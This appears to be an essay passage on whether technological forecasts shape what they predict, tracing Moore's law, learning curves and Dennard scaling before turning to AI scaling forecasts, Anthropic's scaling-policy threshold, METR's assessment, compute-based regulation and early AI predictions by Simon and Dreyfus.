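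Tuomi's figures rule out a law of nature with a fixed rate, and they make it hard to believe that Intel held its processors to a strict two-year schedule. They don't refute the looser claim that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years on average over three decades, which was all a long-range forecaster needed.

### Why MacKenzie calls a trajectory an institution

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter called such persistent patterns of technical change "natural trajectories". In the third chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie objects that the metaphor misleads because it suggests that technology is like a thrown stone, which needs a person to start it but is then steered only by physical forces. Giovanni Dosi, another economist, wrote that technical progress has a momentum "of its own" once it has started down a path. MacKenzie agrees that there is momentum,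 but argues that it comes from engineers, managers and investors, rather than the technology itself, because they expect the pattern to continue and act accordingly.

He concludes that a trajectory is an *institution*, a pattern of behaviour that lasts because people have an interest in it, expect it to last and build it into their routines. Money is an example, since people accept banknotes only because they expect others to accept them later. Similarly, a company that expects its rivals to double their chips' capacity within two years will try to match them, which gives the rivals good reason to expect the same of it.

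The expectation can influence even people who dislike the result. Some critics of nuclear weapons thought more accurate missiles were dangerous because they might tempt a government to strike first. According to MacKenzie, these critics often felt unable to oppose the improvement because they assumed nobody could stop it, and their silence helped it happen.

His most detailed evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how fast these machines would improve, for example tenfold every five years. The designer of one, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he had decided it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. A microchip expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast. He got the remaining factor of 2.5 by having several processors work in parallel, so his beliefs about the competition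 determined a basic feature of the machine's design.

Everybody used the usual rate of progress to judge how much ambition was realistic, so it was a limit for designers as well as a target. A machine twenty times as fast would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few customers would pay over $20 million. Designers who ignored this would have had trouble with their managers and financiers.

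The example is good evidence of how an expectation enters a design, but weaker evidence that the trend depended on that expectation. A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings, and two of those came from faster chips, which the designer had to take as given. MacKenzie had not interviewed Seymour Cray, the most famous supercomputer designer, or the designers of the Japanese machines, although he thought they had reasoned similarly. He had no comparable evidence about Moore's law itself, and complained that hardly anyone had published research on its causes.

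### How companies kept to the curve

Belief in Moore's law cannot explain how the doubling began. The number of components on a chip had already been doubling for six years when Moore described the trend. The name "Moore's law" caught on only in the 1970s, and Moore later recalled that nobody seemed to be planning a business around his 1975 forecast. But a vaguer optimism did play a part. In the early 1960s Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague at Fairchild, promised to sell chips for much less than they cost to make, because he expected the cost to drop quickly.

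Foreign competition did more to set the pace. From 1976 to 1979 the Japanese government helped pay for joint research by five electronics companies, which were then behind their American rivals. The next big product was a memory chip that held 64 kilobits. Most American manufacturers tried to get ahead by building it with new techniques they would need for the following generation, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of world sales of this type of memory.

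Before the Japanese entered the market, the American delays would probably have held up the whole generation of chips, because no other manufacturer could have met the demand. Afterwards, companies lost customers if they fell behind the usual pace or tried to move too far ahead of it. The pace limited ambition here too, much as MacKenzie describes, but the pressure came at least as much from competitors' products as from belief in Moore's law.

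Chip makers also needed a shared timetable, as the historian Cyrus Mody discusses in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* (2015). Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, so a company that changes one step needs suppliers of machines and materials to change others, often years in advance. Fairchild and Intel had made this coordination harder by doing little long-range research of their own, and their success encouraged other chip makers to leave such research to equipment makers, universities and government programmes. Moore's law gave these organisations a common target even when they did not know exactly what the others were doing. David Brock, another historian, compares it to an act of Congress, which the industry's leading institutions passed because it was useful.

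The industry wrote the target down in *roadmaps*, documents that list what manufacturing must achieve and by when. American companies published a national roadmap in 1992, and an international one followed in 1998, according to *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* (2021). Schaller (1996), in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"*, reports that the national roadmap took Moore's law as its baseline, and quotes Moore calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace with the law. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) quotes Carver Mead, the engineer who named the law, as saying that it is "not a law of physics, it's about human belief". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses the roadmaps to illustrate how forecasts, including those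 of AI, can influence what they predict.

But roadmaps also followed events. *A Universal Multi-Hierarchy Figure-of-Merit for On-Chip Computing and Communications* (2016) points out that the international roadmap's predictions were revised several times to match a slowing trend. Tuomi found that the 2001 edition defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months while assuming that transistors on microprocessors would double only every three years. If the industry had simply been fulfilling its own prophecy, these revisions would not have been necessary.

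### Do costs fall with experience, whatever people believe?

An economist might explain the same history without mentioning prophecies. In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed that the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. This relationship is a *learning curve*:

cost = a × Q^(−w)

Q is the total number made so far, a is the cost of the first unit, and w sets how quickly the cost falls. If each doubling of Q cuts the cost by 20 per cent, w is about 0.32. Ford's Model T followed such a curve quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

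Suppose total output doubles every year. The learning curve then predicts that costs will fall by 20 per cent a year, and so does extending the past trend in cost over time. The two forecasts differ only when output growth changes. If total output starts to double every two years instead, the learning curve predicts that the cost after ten years will be 33 per cent of its starting value, while the extended trend predicts 11 per cent.

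In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues backtested six such formulas against cost data for 62 technologies. Wright's learning curve did best. An exponential decline in cost over time, which they called Moore's law, was "not far behind" (abstract, quoted in *Technological Parasitism*, 2019). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) explains why the gap was small. One bad year hardly affects cumulative output, which grows at a fairly steady rate in most industries. Data from a steadily growing industry therefore cannot separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time.

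Falling costs may also increase production, since people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) avoided this problem in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* by studying American military production in the Second World War. The government ordered weapons because it was at war, not because they had become cheap. Production also rose and then fell, so the rate of production, total output to date and time no longer moved together, as a summary of the study by the research institute INET Oxford explains. The researchers attributed about half of the fall in costs to growing experience and half to a trend over time that did not depend on experience.

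Microchips differ from weapons, but the result suggests that a learning curve alone is unlikely to explain Moore's law. Experience in the chip industry also depended partly on belief. Noyce set low prices because of what he expected to happen, and those prices helped create the sales from which Fairchild's engineers learned.

### How physical limits stopped clock speeds

Belief and experience could not keep the clock speed of chips rising. Clock speed is the number of basic steps a processor takes each second, and for decades it rose as transistors shrank. A rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard explains why. If engineers make a transistor 1.4 times smaller in each direction and lower its voltage by the same factor, it switches about 1.4 times faster and uses half the power. It also takes up half the area, so a chip with twice as many transistors gives off no more heat than before.

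In the early 2000s transistors shrank below 100 nanometres, and current began to leak through them even when they were switched off. Engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without making the leakage worse. At a constant voltage, a smaller transistor that switches 1.4 times faster uses as much power as the old one, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the heat. Clock speeds levelled off around 2006, and manufacturers began to put several processors on each chip.

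Chip makers still had their roadmap, their competitors and every commercial reason to want faster clocks. That is strong evidence against the idea that a shared belief is enough to sustain a trend, though MacKenzie never claimed that it was. The 1980s are hard to reconcile with the opposite view, held by the writer Kevin Kelly, that Moore's law is inherent in the materials and people can do little to hurry or delay it. The properties of silicon did not change in those years, but Tuomi reports that the speed of Intel's processors, in instructions per second, stopped rising for about three and a half years after 1982. In 1984 and 1985 demand was about a third of what customers had predicted, and Intel gave up making memory chips rather than spend $400 million on new facilities.

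Companies also had to spend more and more to keep pace with Moore's law. The price of a new chip factory grew roughly exponentially and reached $2 billion in 2002. Mack notes that the industry had expected to print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light by 2004 but was still waiting to do so in 2015. In the meantime, manufacturers printed the same pattern in several passes, which cost more. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a 2022 remark by the chief technology officer of the chip designer AMD that transistors would keep improving but were getting more expensive.

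### What evidence would separate the explanations?

The most useful evidence would show what managers did when their engineers fell short of the curve. If the expected rate governed their behaviour, they would have spent more or changed the design until they caught up. If they delivered late and revised the plan, the law only described what they were doing anyway. The record contains both responses. Motorola and Texas Instruments redesigned their 64-kilobit chips at enormous cost to keep pace with Japanese manufacturers, but the roadmap's targets were repeatedly moved.

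Slumps would be another good test. When sales collapse, factories gain experience more slowly, so a learning curve predicts slower progress. MacKenzie's theory predicts little change as long as companies still believe in the schedule and can pay for it. The slump of 1984 and 1985 is an obvious case to study, but a difficult one because companies lost money and confidence at the same time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used data on 53 technologies and noted that costs often fall exponentially, at a rate that differs from one technology to another. The chip industry was unusual in having a famous law and an official roadmap, so it seems a trend can be fairly steady without either. But technologies that failed early rarely leave long cost records, which probably makes steady progress look more common than it is.

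The present evidence suggests that silicon made it possible to keep shrinking transistors and that growing sales paid for the work. Shared expectations probably had their largest effect on the timing, because they helped suppliers coordinate and helped managers decide how much to attempt.

### Why extending the line worked for so long

A forecaster could extend the trend line without settling any of this. The forecast required only that the causes, whatever they were, kept operating together. It also helped that engineers could replace one source of growth with another. When they could no longer save space through clever layouts, they relied on finer circuit lines and bigger chips. When clock speeds stopped rising, they used the extra transistors to add processors.

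Farmer and Lafond worked out how far such a forecast is likely to miss. They treat the logarithm of cost as a quantity that changes by the same average amount every year, plus a random shock. In the simplest version, where one year's shock is unrelated to the next, the variance of the forecast error is

σ² × (T + T²/m)

where σ is the typical size of a yearly shock, T is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of years of past data. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen, and the second from measuring the slope on a limited record. Applied to Moore's forecast in 1965, with six years of data and ten years to predict, the bracket comes to 26.7, and more than 60 per cent of that is uncertainty about the slope. Somebody with thirty years of data would have got 13.3, or half the variance.

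The formula assumes a constant average rate, so no one could have used it to predict that clock speeds would level off while transistor counts kept rising. A forecaster in 2000 would have had to ask an engineer how much further the voltage could fall.

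## Do forecasts of AI change what they forecast?

For about a decade, many AI companies have worked from the same expectation, though they have no official roadmap like the one chip makers shared. They expect neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, to get better when they are made larger and trained with more compute. People who believe this spend more on compute. If their models then improve, the forecast looks correct, but it may also have helped cause the improvement.

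### From a belief to a result

In this argument, a forecaster predicts that bigger models will be more capable, so investors provide money and researchers join AI companies. The companies buy chips and run more experiments, their next models are better, and that success attracts more money.

MacKenzie's London Review of Books article *AI's Scale* (2026) traces the belief back to a time when it attracted hardly any money. For decades most AI researchers preferred "symbolic" systems, which apply rules written by people. Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto was among the few who kept working on neural networks, although other methods usually worked a little better. He later concluded that the networks had been too small. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in an image-recognition contest. It ran on two graphics chips in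 Krizhevsky's bedroom, and its error rate was 40 per cent lower than that of the best conventional rival.

This history counts against the view that belief produced the technology. Hinton believed in neural networks for decades before the results came, and those results cost little to produce. By then Nvidia was selling fast chips for video games, and researchers led by Fei-Fei Li at Stanford had recruited some 49,000 people online to label millions of pictures.

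Belief mattered more once progress became expensive. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI in 2015 with Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others. Altman recalls an almost religious confidence there that networks would keep improving as they grew. The scaling-law study of 2020 gave OpenAI's researchers a way to check this, and in February 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that it appeared one could spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains.

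Anthropic made a similar case to investors in October 2026, when it filed to go public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the core of the company's business plan as getting AI to improve AI, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand and roughly $800 billion in computing commitments, so it could pay for most of those commitments only with income and investment it didn't have yet.

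It is harder to say how much of the money is there because of the forecasts. Anthropic also has paying customers and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. MacKenzie mentions another motive, the widespread sense that the company with the best model will take most of the market. The compute used in leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, so the scaling laws published in 2020 cannot have started that growth and at most helped to justify continuing it.

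### Three grades of performativity

MacKenzie developed his account of performativity by studying finance, particularly options, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. Economists built the Black–Scholes model to calculate what an option should cost. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) summarises MacKenzie's three grades of performativity. Performativity is *generic* if people use a model at all, and *effective* if using it changes what they do. It is *Barnesian*, after the sociologist Barry Barnes, if using the model makes the world more like the model. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that Black–Scholes was Barnesian, because traders who relied on it helped move prices towards the ones it gave.

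Generic performativity proves very little. *MacKenzie's Engine* (2006), an essay on MacKenzie's work, points out that people always "perform" markets in this weak sense, because markets consist of what people do together. Unlike Halley's comet, an options exchange could not carry on without people. At the other extreme is the idea that any formula for option prices would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it, which MacKenzie rejects as "crude".

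The term "performative" comes from the philosopher J. L. Austin, whose best-known example is a wedding. Somebody who says "I do" at the right point in the ceremony gets married by saying it. Maki's *Saving Austin from MacKenzie* criticises MacKenzie's use of the idea, and AI forecasts show why it matters whether a statement makes itself true or only helps cause what it describes. Announcing that a model will be more capable can only make it so by first changing somebody's budget or what somebody works on.

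Suppose companies would spend $20 billion on AI chips next year if nobody published a forecast, and that every dollar forecast leads them to spend an extra 50 cents:

spending = 20 + 0.5 × forecast

Suppose companies spend $20 billion plus half of whatever analysts forecast. If analysts forecast $100 billion, companies spend $70 billion. The forecast has moved spending much closer to the predicted figure, which is Barnesian performativity, but it is still $30 billion too high. Only a forecast of $40 billion comes exactly true. Computer scientists call such a forecast *performatively stable*, meaning that it is still right after people have acted on it. The "crude" claim that MacKenzie rejects would require companies to spend exactly what analysts forecast, so that every forecast came true.

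There is good evidence that scaling laws have been effective in MacKenzie's sense. Developers built very large models after Kaplan and colleagues recommended in 2020 that they prioritize model size over the amount of training text. They had good reason to change course when Hoffmann and colleagues corrected that advice in 2022.

But the same episode counts against Barnesian performativity, at least for the relationship between compute and loss. Developers acted on the 2020 advice, but that did not make it correct. Hoffmann and colleagues could still find a better way to divide the compute, because how a network learns did not depend on what its builders had read. The growth of spending is a better candidate for this effect, because forecasts of spending are about what people will do, and people can act partly because they have read the forecast. Nobody has yet measured how strong that effect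 is.

### Did models become increasingly disappointing?

In *AI's Scale*, MacKenzie highlights the word "log" in Altman's statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the *log* of the resources used to train and run it. If that is right, going from 10 units of resources to 100 brings as much improvement as going from 1 to 10, though it takes ten times as many additional resources. MacKenzie describes a "relatively benign" scenario in which each new model is a little better than the last, the improvements become "increasingly disappointing", and the investment bubble slowly deflates. He doubts that it would happen so gently, since financial markets tend to keep a bubble growing until some small event bursts it.

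Whether the logarithm leads to disappointing models depends on how resources grow. If a company quadruples its resources every year, from 1 to 4, 16 and 64, the logarithms (to base 10) are 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8, so every year brings the same improvement. If it instead adds 3 units a year, going from 1 to 4, 7 and 10, the logarithms are 0, 0.6, 0.85 and 1, so each year brings a smaller improvement. MacKenzie reports that compute has been growing at least fourfold a year. His scenario therefore also requires that investors stop paying for this growth or that something else run short.

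MacKenzie suggests that training text may run short. Sutskever has compared human writing on the internet to a fossil fuel, created once and now largely used up. One specialist told MacKenzie that AI systems might soon produce useful training data themselves. But the language researcher Lonneke van der Plas cautioned him that much of the Maltese text online is poor machine translation, and that a model trained on all the Maltese text online performs worse than one trained on a careful selection.

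Evidence from later in 2026 goes against the scenario. Staff of the evaluator METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October, interviewing employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures. Scores on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

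The speed-up is smaller, about 1.4 times, when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative. Even by the lowest of these figures, progress was at least as fast as before.

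METR guesses that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration comes from AI helping with the research, which Altman's formula omits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. MacKenzie set no date for his scenario, so models could still start to disappoint or investors could still take fright. But a reader who had used it as a forecast for 2026 would have done worse than one who extended the trend.

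### Which parts of a forecast can belief change?

A forecast that AI will reach some level by a certain date depends on how much performance a given amount of compute produces, how fast compute grows, and what level people agree to call success. In an invented example, a model scores 50 points today and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, with training methods unchanged.

| | Investors believe the forecast | Investors doubt it |
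|---|---|---|
| Gain from ten times the compute | 10 points | 10 points |
| Growth of compute per year | 4-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Score after five years | 80 | 59 |
| Years until the score is 75 | 4.2 | 14.2 |
| Years until the score is 65 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

Believers reach a score of 75 ten years earlier than doubters because they buy more compute. If a company then announces that 65 was good enough all along, success comes 1.7 years earlier for believers and 5.7 years earlier for doubters, though the models haven't changed. Opinions don't affect the first row, however, so investors who expected 20 points from each tenfold increase in compute would still get 10.

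In one column, a forecaster predicted 80 points in five years, investors believed it, and the score is 80. In the other, a forecaster predicted 59, investors lost interest, and the score is 59. Both could claim to be right, but each would have been badly wrong if investors had believed the other. A forecaster who predicted only that ten times the compute would add 10 points is right in both columns.

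The level that counts as success is quite easy to change. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published by the research organisation RAND, describes how Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking based on people's preferences. That version was substantially different from the one Meta released to the public. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI), the target of many long-range forecasts, is even easier to redefine. It usually means a system that can do most or all intellectual work as well as people, but companies and researchers disagree about which work and how well.

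Belief can affect the first quantity indirectly. A company with more money can hire more researchers, who may find methods that get more out of the same compute. Davidson also points out that some methods help much more in large training runs, so spending on compute produces some of the efficiency gains. The example holds training methods fixed to exclude these effects. But even a generous research budget cannot guarantee a discovery, as Hinton's years of inferior results suggest, so a real forecast needs a separate estimate of progress in training methods.

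### Forecasts written into laws and policies

Forecasts can also change the rules that companies work under. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model counts as a possible "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. A 2025 California law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators needed a number that a company would know before it finished a model, and they took their unit from research on compute, so these laws are examples of Jasanoff's co-production.

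The rules also contain a forecast that a fixed amount of compute will keep identifying the models that matter. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today can be matched in two years with 2.8 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds. The EU's lawmakers partly foresaw this and allowed the European Commission to designate smaller models as well.

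Anthropic's disclosure that it had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations shows how quickly such a rule can become outdated. There is no evidence that the company stayed below the threshold to avoid regulation, and saving compute is reason enough. The disclosure also affects plans for future rules, such as Plan A, a proposal that backslashN discussed on LessWrong. Plan A would let researchers publish better algorithms on the assumption that governments were monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. That assumption fails if much smaller clusters can exploit them too.

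OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the discussion but sees drawbacks in such a limit. Because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, a company could keep the promise and still build a much more capable model, as the successive versions of Claude Sonnet show. Loss would also become less useful to forecasters, because companies would have a reason to focus on improvements the limit did not cover.

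Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an expectation can be enough to cross a threshold. The policy lists capabilities that call for stronger precautions, including the automation of AI research. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it comes to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation and likely to lead to further acceleration.

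A doubled rate means as much progress in one year as the company would normally make in two. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At the doubled rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. To count as doubled, progress must be twice as fast as both the rate expected without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress seen without it.

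In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

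On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. The day before, it had written in a document about its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold. Zinner explains that the two statements are compatible, because the first is about the direction of the company's research and the second is about a single model.

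There is a good reason to let an expectation count: benchmark results appear only after companies have done the research and trained the models, so a company that waits for them may take precautions too late. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had noticed one significant acceleration only afterwards. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is also tiny compared with METR's margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8, so measurement could hardly have settled the matter without somebody's judgement.

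As a forecast, though, the statement is almost impossible to score. Anthropic did not say how much acceleration it expects, when, or from which models, and forecasts for future models are among the material METR could not publish. The statement does affect what Anthropic has undertaken to do. At this threshold, the company plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and comprehensive logs of its important AI development work, which other AI systems would search for signs of trouble. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them on its own. If the precautions slow its research, the expected doubling may never show up in the data, and the decision to take them could wrongly look like a mistake.

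### Does it matter who profits from a forecast?

Several scholars have studied how predictions of AGI bring money and authority to the people who make them. Barkett finds that the 2024 essays by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both claim that AGI is inevitable and suggest that their own companies are essential. Both men also reject the role of prophet but go on to make prophecies, and both admit to risks while remaining hopeful overall. The essays differ in almost every other way. Altman's is about a thousand words long, while Amodei's is about ten thousand and has many more qualifications.

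The two companies are competitors and have every reason to sound different, so Barkett concludes that the similarities between the essays come from the companies' position. That is plausible, but with only two essays, imitation or a shared audience could also explain much of the similarity. Barkett acknowledges that close reading cannot show whether anyone believed the essays. His work therefore describes the promises well but does not show that they brought in money.

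*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such promises might survive disappointment. Ordinary hype peaks and then fades when the product falls short. *Deep hype* is a promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time, so nobody can show that it has failed, and investors stay interested. It also helps that "general intelligence" is vague. If a company promises insulin and the insulin does not work, the promise has failed, but a company that promises general intelligence can always apply the promise to a new product.

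This is a fair description of some AGI talk, but not of forecasts in general. Anyone can check a predicted loss or benchmark score within months, and METR's time horizons have dates attached. Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as lacking technical feasibility, but that claim needs evidence about machines rather than about the incentives of venture capitalists.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, go further and treat much of the debate about AI's capabilities as a "decoy". They argue that companies and financiers are quietly gaining control of chips, energy and data centres while scholars dispute what AI is and can do. In their view, even critics help, because criticism of AI's powers draws more attention and money to it. They are right that a warning can work as an advertisement, but their claim that no one can resolve what AI can or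 cannot do is too strong. Researchers can find out whether a system completes a given task, and a regulator who wants to hold a company to account will often need to know.

A forecast can serve its author's interests and still be true. Gordon Moore was working for a chip maker when he predicted in 1965 that chips would hold many more components at a lower cost per component, and he was right. An interest does make the forecast weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that progress will be fast. If a company would predict fast progress 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was coming, the prediction carries no information and the reader should stay at 40. If the company would predict it 90 per cent of the time when it was coming and 60 per cent when it was not, the reader should move to 50. The company's self-interest does not push the estimate below 40 in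 either case.

Independent measurement is much more useful than arguing about motives. METR accepted no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic decided which evidence METR could publish.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Sometimes acting on a prediction makes it less accurate. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases in which people undermine a model's assumptions by using the model. The stock-market crash of October 1987 is a common example. Many large funds followed a technique derived from option theory that required them to sell shares as prices fell. The theory assumes that such sales do not move prices. But many funds sold at once, and their sales did move prices, which probably made the crash worse.

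In the earlier example about chips, a self-defeating forecast would enter the equation with a minus sign. Suppose forecasts of heavy spending frighten governments into restricting it, so that spending = 60 − 0.5 × forecast, in billions of dollars. A forecast of $80 billion then leads to spending of only $20 billion. Optimistic forecasts of AI could also defeat themselves by encouraging so much building that investors lose money and stop investing for several years.

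People who forecast a disaster usually hope that their warning will lead someone to prevent it, which would make the forecast wrong. On 12 September 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was inside Anthropic at the time, gathering the data from which it concluded that the company had sped up. Until then, competition had evidently influenced the company more than his warning had.

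Resistance may also come from outside the industry. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over society's decisions while nobody objects. He expects people to organise against such a future once they believe it is coming, and suggests that the most serious disruption may come partly from these reactions. His examples include hunger strikes, attempts to spoil training data, and the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which was partly about obtaining rules on the use of AI. These examples give forecasters reactions to watch for, but Jedlička does not estimate how strong any of them will be, and he accepts that present protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

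Self-defeating forecasts are hard to score. A forecaster whose warning led to effective precautions deserves credit, but anyone who predicted a disaster that didn't happen can claim to have prevented it. The claim is believable only if the forecaster said beforehand which precautions would prevent the disaster and others can check that people took them.

The RAND report calls this problem *reflexivity*. (Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did most of the drafting, under the direction of RAND's researchers.) It argues that optimistic forecasts can speed up AI by attracting money and talent, while pessimistic ones can slow it by discouraging investment. A shared timeline can also help, for example, safety researchers and regulators prepare for the same date. But forecasters and AI companies belong to overlapping social circles, so they may all make the same mistake.

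RAND does not apply this point to its own ranking of the evidence. It rates investment in AI as a highly robust signal because investors are risking their own money, and it gives the same rating to the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. If some investors put money in because they read the forecasts, someone who counts both signals is partly counting the same evidence twice. An investment is much better evidence when the investor has seen a company's unpublished test results.

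## Who predicted the course of computing better before large language models?

Four disputes from before large language models produced forecasts that can now be scored. Two were about what AI programs would be able to do, and two were about mathematical proofs that a program or a chip works as intended. STS scholars published a prediction in only one of these disputes. The other critics were a philosopher and several computer scientists, and STS scholars have since taken up some of their arguments.

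### What Simon and Newell expected by 1967

In November 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers that there were now machines that could think, learn and create. He and his colleague Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, published the talk the next year. They predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about such programs.

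When a correspondent asked about the chess prediction four decades later, Simon (1998) told him to read the whole article for the reasons. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints some of those reasons, which are examples of working programs. One designed small electric motors from a customer's specifications. Another played a fair game of checkers, and several could play rudimentary chess. A computer at the University of Illinois composed music that a "competent judge" had told Simon was interesting. Simon also thought research was moving fast. But he had a handful of examples and no series of measurements, so he could not tell from his evidence whether the chess prediction would take ten years or forty to come true.

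Some early objections came from mathematicians. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that Richard Bellman, who invented a widely used method of optimisation, called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. His point also applies to scoring predictions, because it is clear whether a machine has become world chess champion, but people can disagree about whether it has proved an "important" theorem.

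By November 1967, no computer had become chess champion or proved an important theorem. *The Mechanization of Mathematics* dates the success with theorems to December 1996, after a program at Argonne National Laboratory had settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that mathematicians had been unable to answer for about sixty years. It treats the music prediction as having come true much earlier. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997. Simon's predictions about chess and theorems thus came true, but took about four times as long as he had said. Psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing, but most of their theories never became programs.

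### What did Dreyfus say about chess?

RAND, where Newell and Simon did some of their research, asked the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI programme. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the field's promises with its results. Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 35 moves. Five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and one of its pioneers now called the outlook grim. In 1957 a researcher had promised that within about two years a device would read a whole printed page at a glance, but it still did not exist. Dreyfus saw a pattern in which programs quickly succeeded at simple tasks and then stalled.

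His explanation was that people handle hard tasks in ways a digital computer cannot copy. A chess player notices that a rook is undefended, or that one side of the board looks weak, and only then "counts out" particular moves. Newell and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving. A program without this sense of where to look must search every possible move, and the number of positions multiplies with each move it looks ahead.

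Dreyfus therefore expected computers to do well at rote association, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and at simple formal problems such as noughts and crosses, elementary logic and checkers. He thought they would make only a little progress on complex formal problems such as chess and go. He considered everyday informal tasks, such as translating a sentence in context or recognising a distorted shape, out of reach altogether, and wrote that machines that could do them "could not be digital computers".

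Dreyfus wrote that no program could yet play "even amateur chess", but his critics often remember him as saying that a computer would never play good chess. In 1967 Mac Hack, a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), beat him. The defeat was embarrassing but did not contradict what he had written. It did count against his broader opinion that AI was already close to its limits.

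Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, identified the weak step in Dreyfus's argument in a 1968 reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of treating his own inability to imagine how an algorithm could do something as a reason to believe that no algorithm could. Chess shows why this matters. A player usually has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead six moves, three by each side, means considering about 1.8 billion positions. Programmers learned to skip lines that cannot affect the choice of move, which at best reduces the work to roughly the square root of that number. Each further move then multiplies the work by about six instead of 35. If computer speed doubles every two years, a program can look one move further ahead about every five years.

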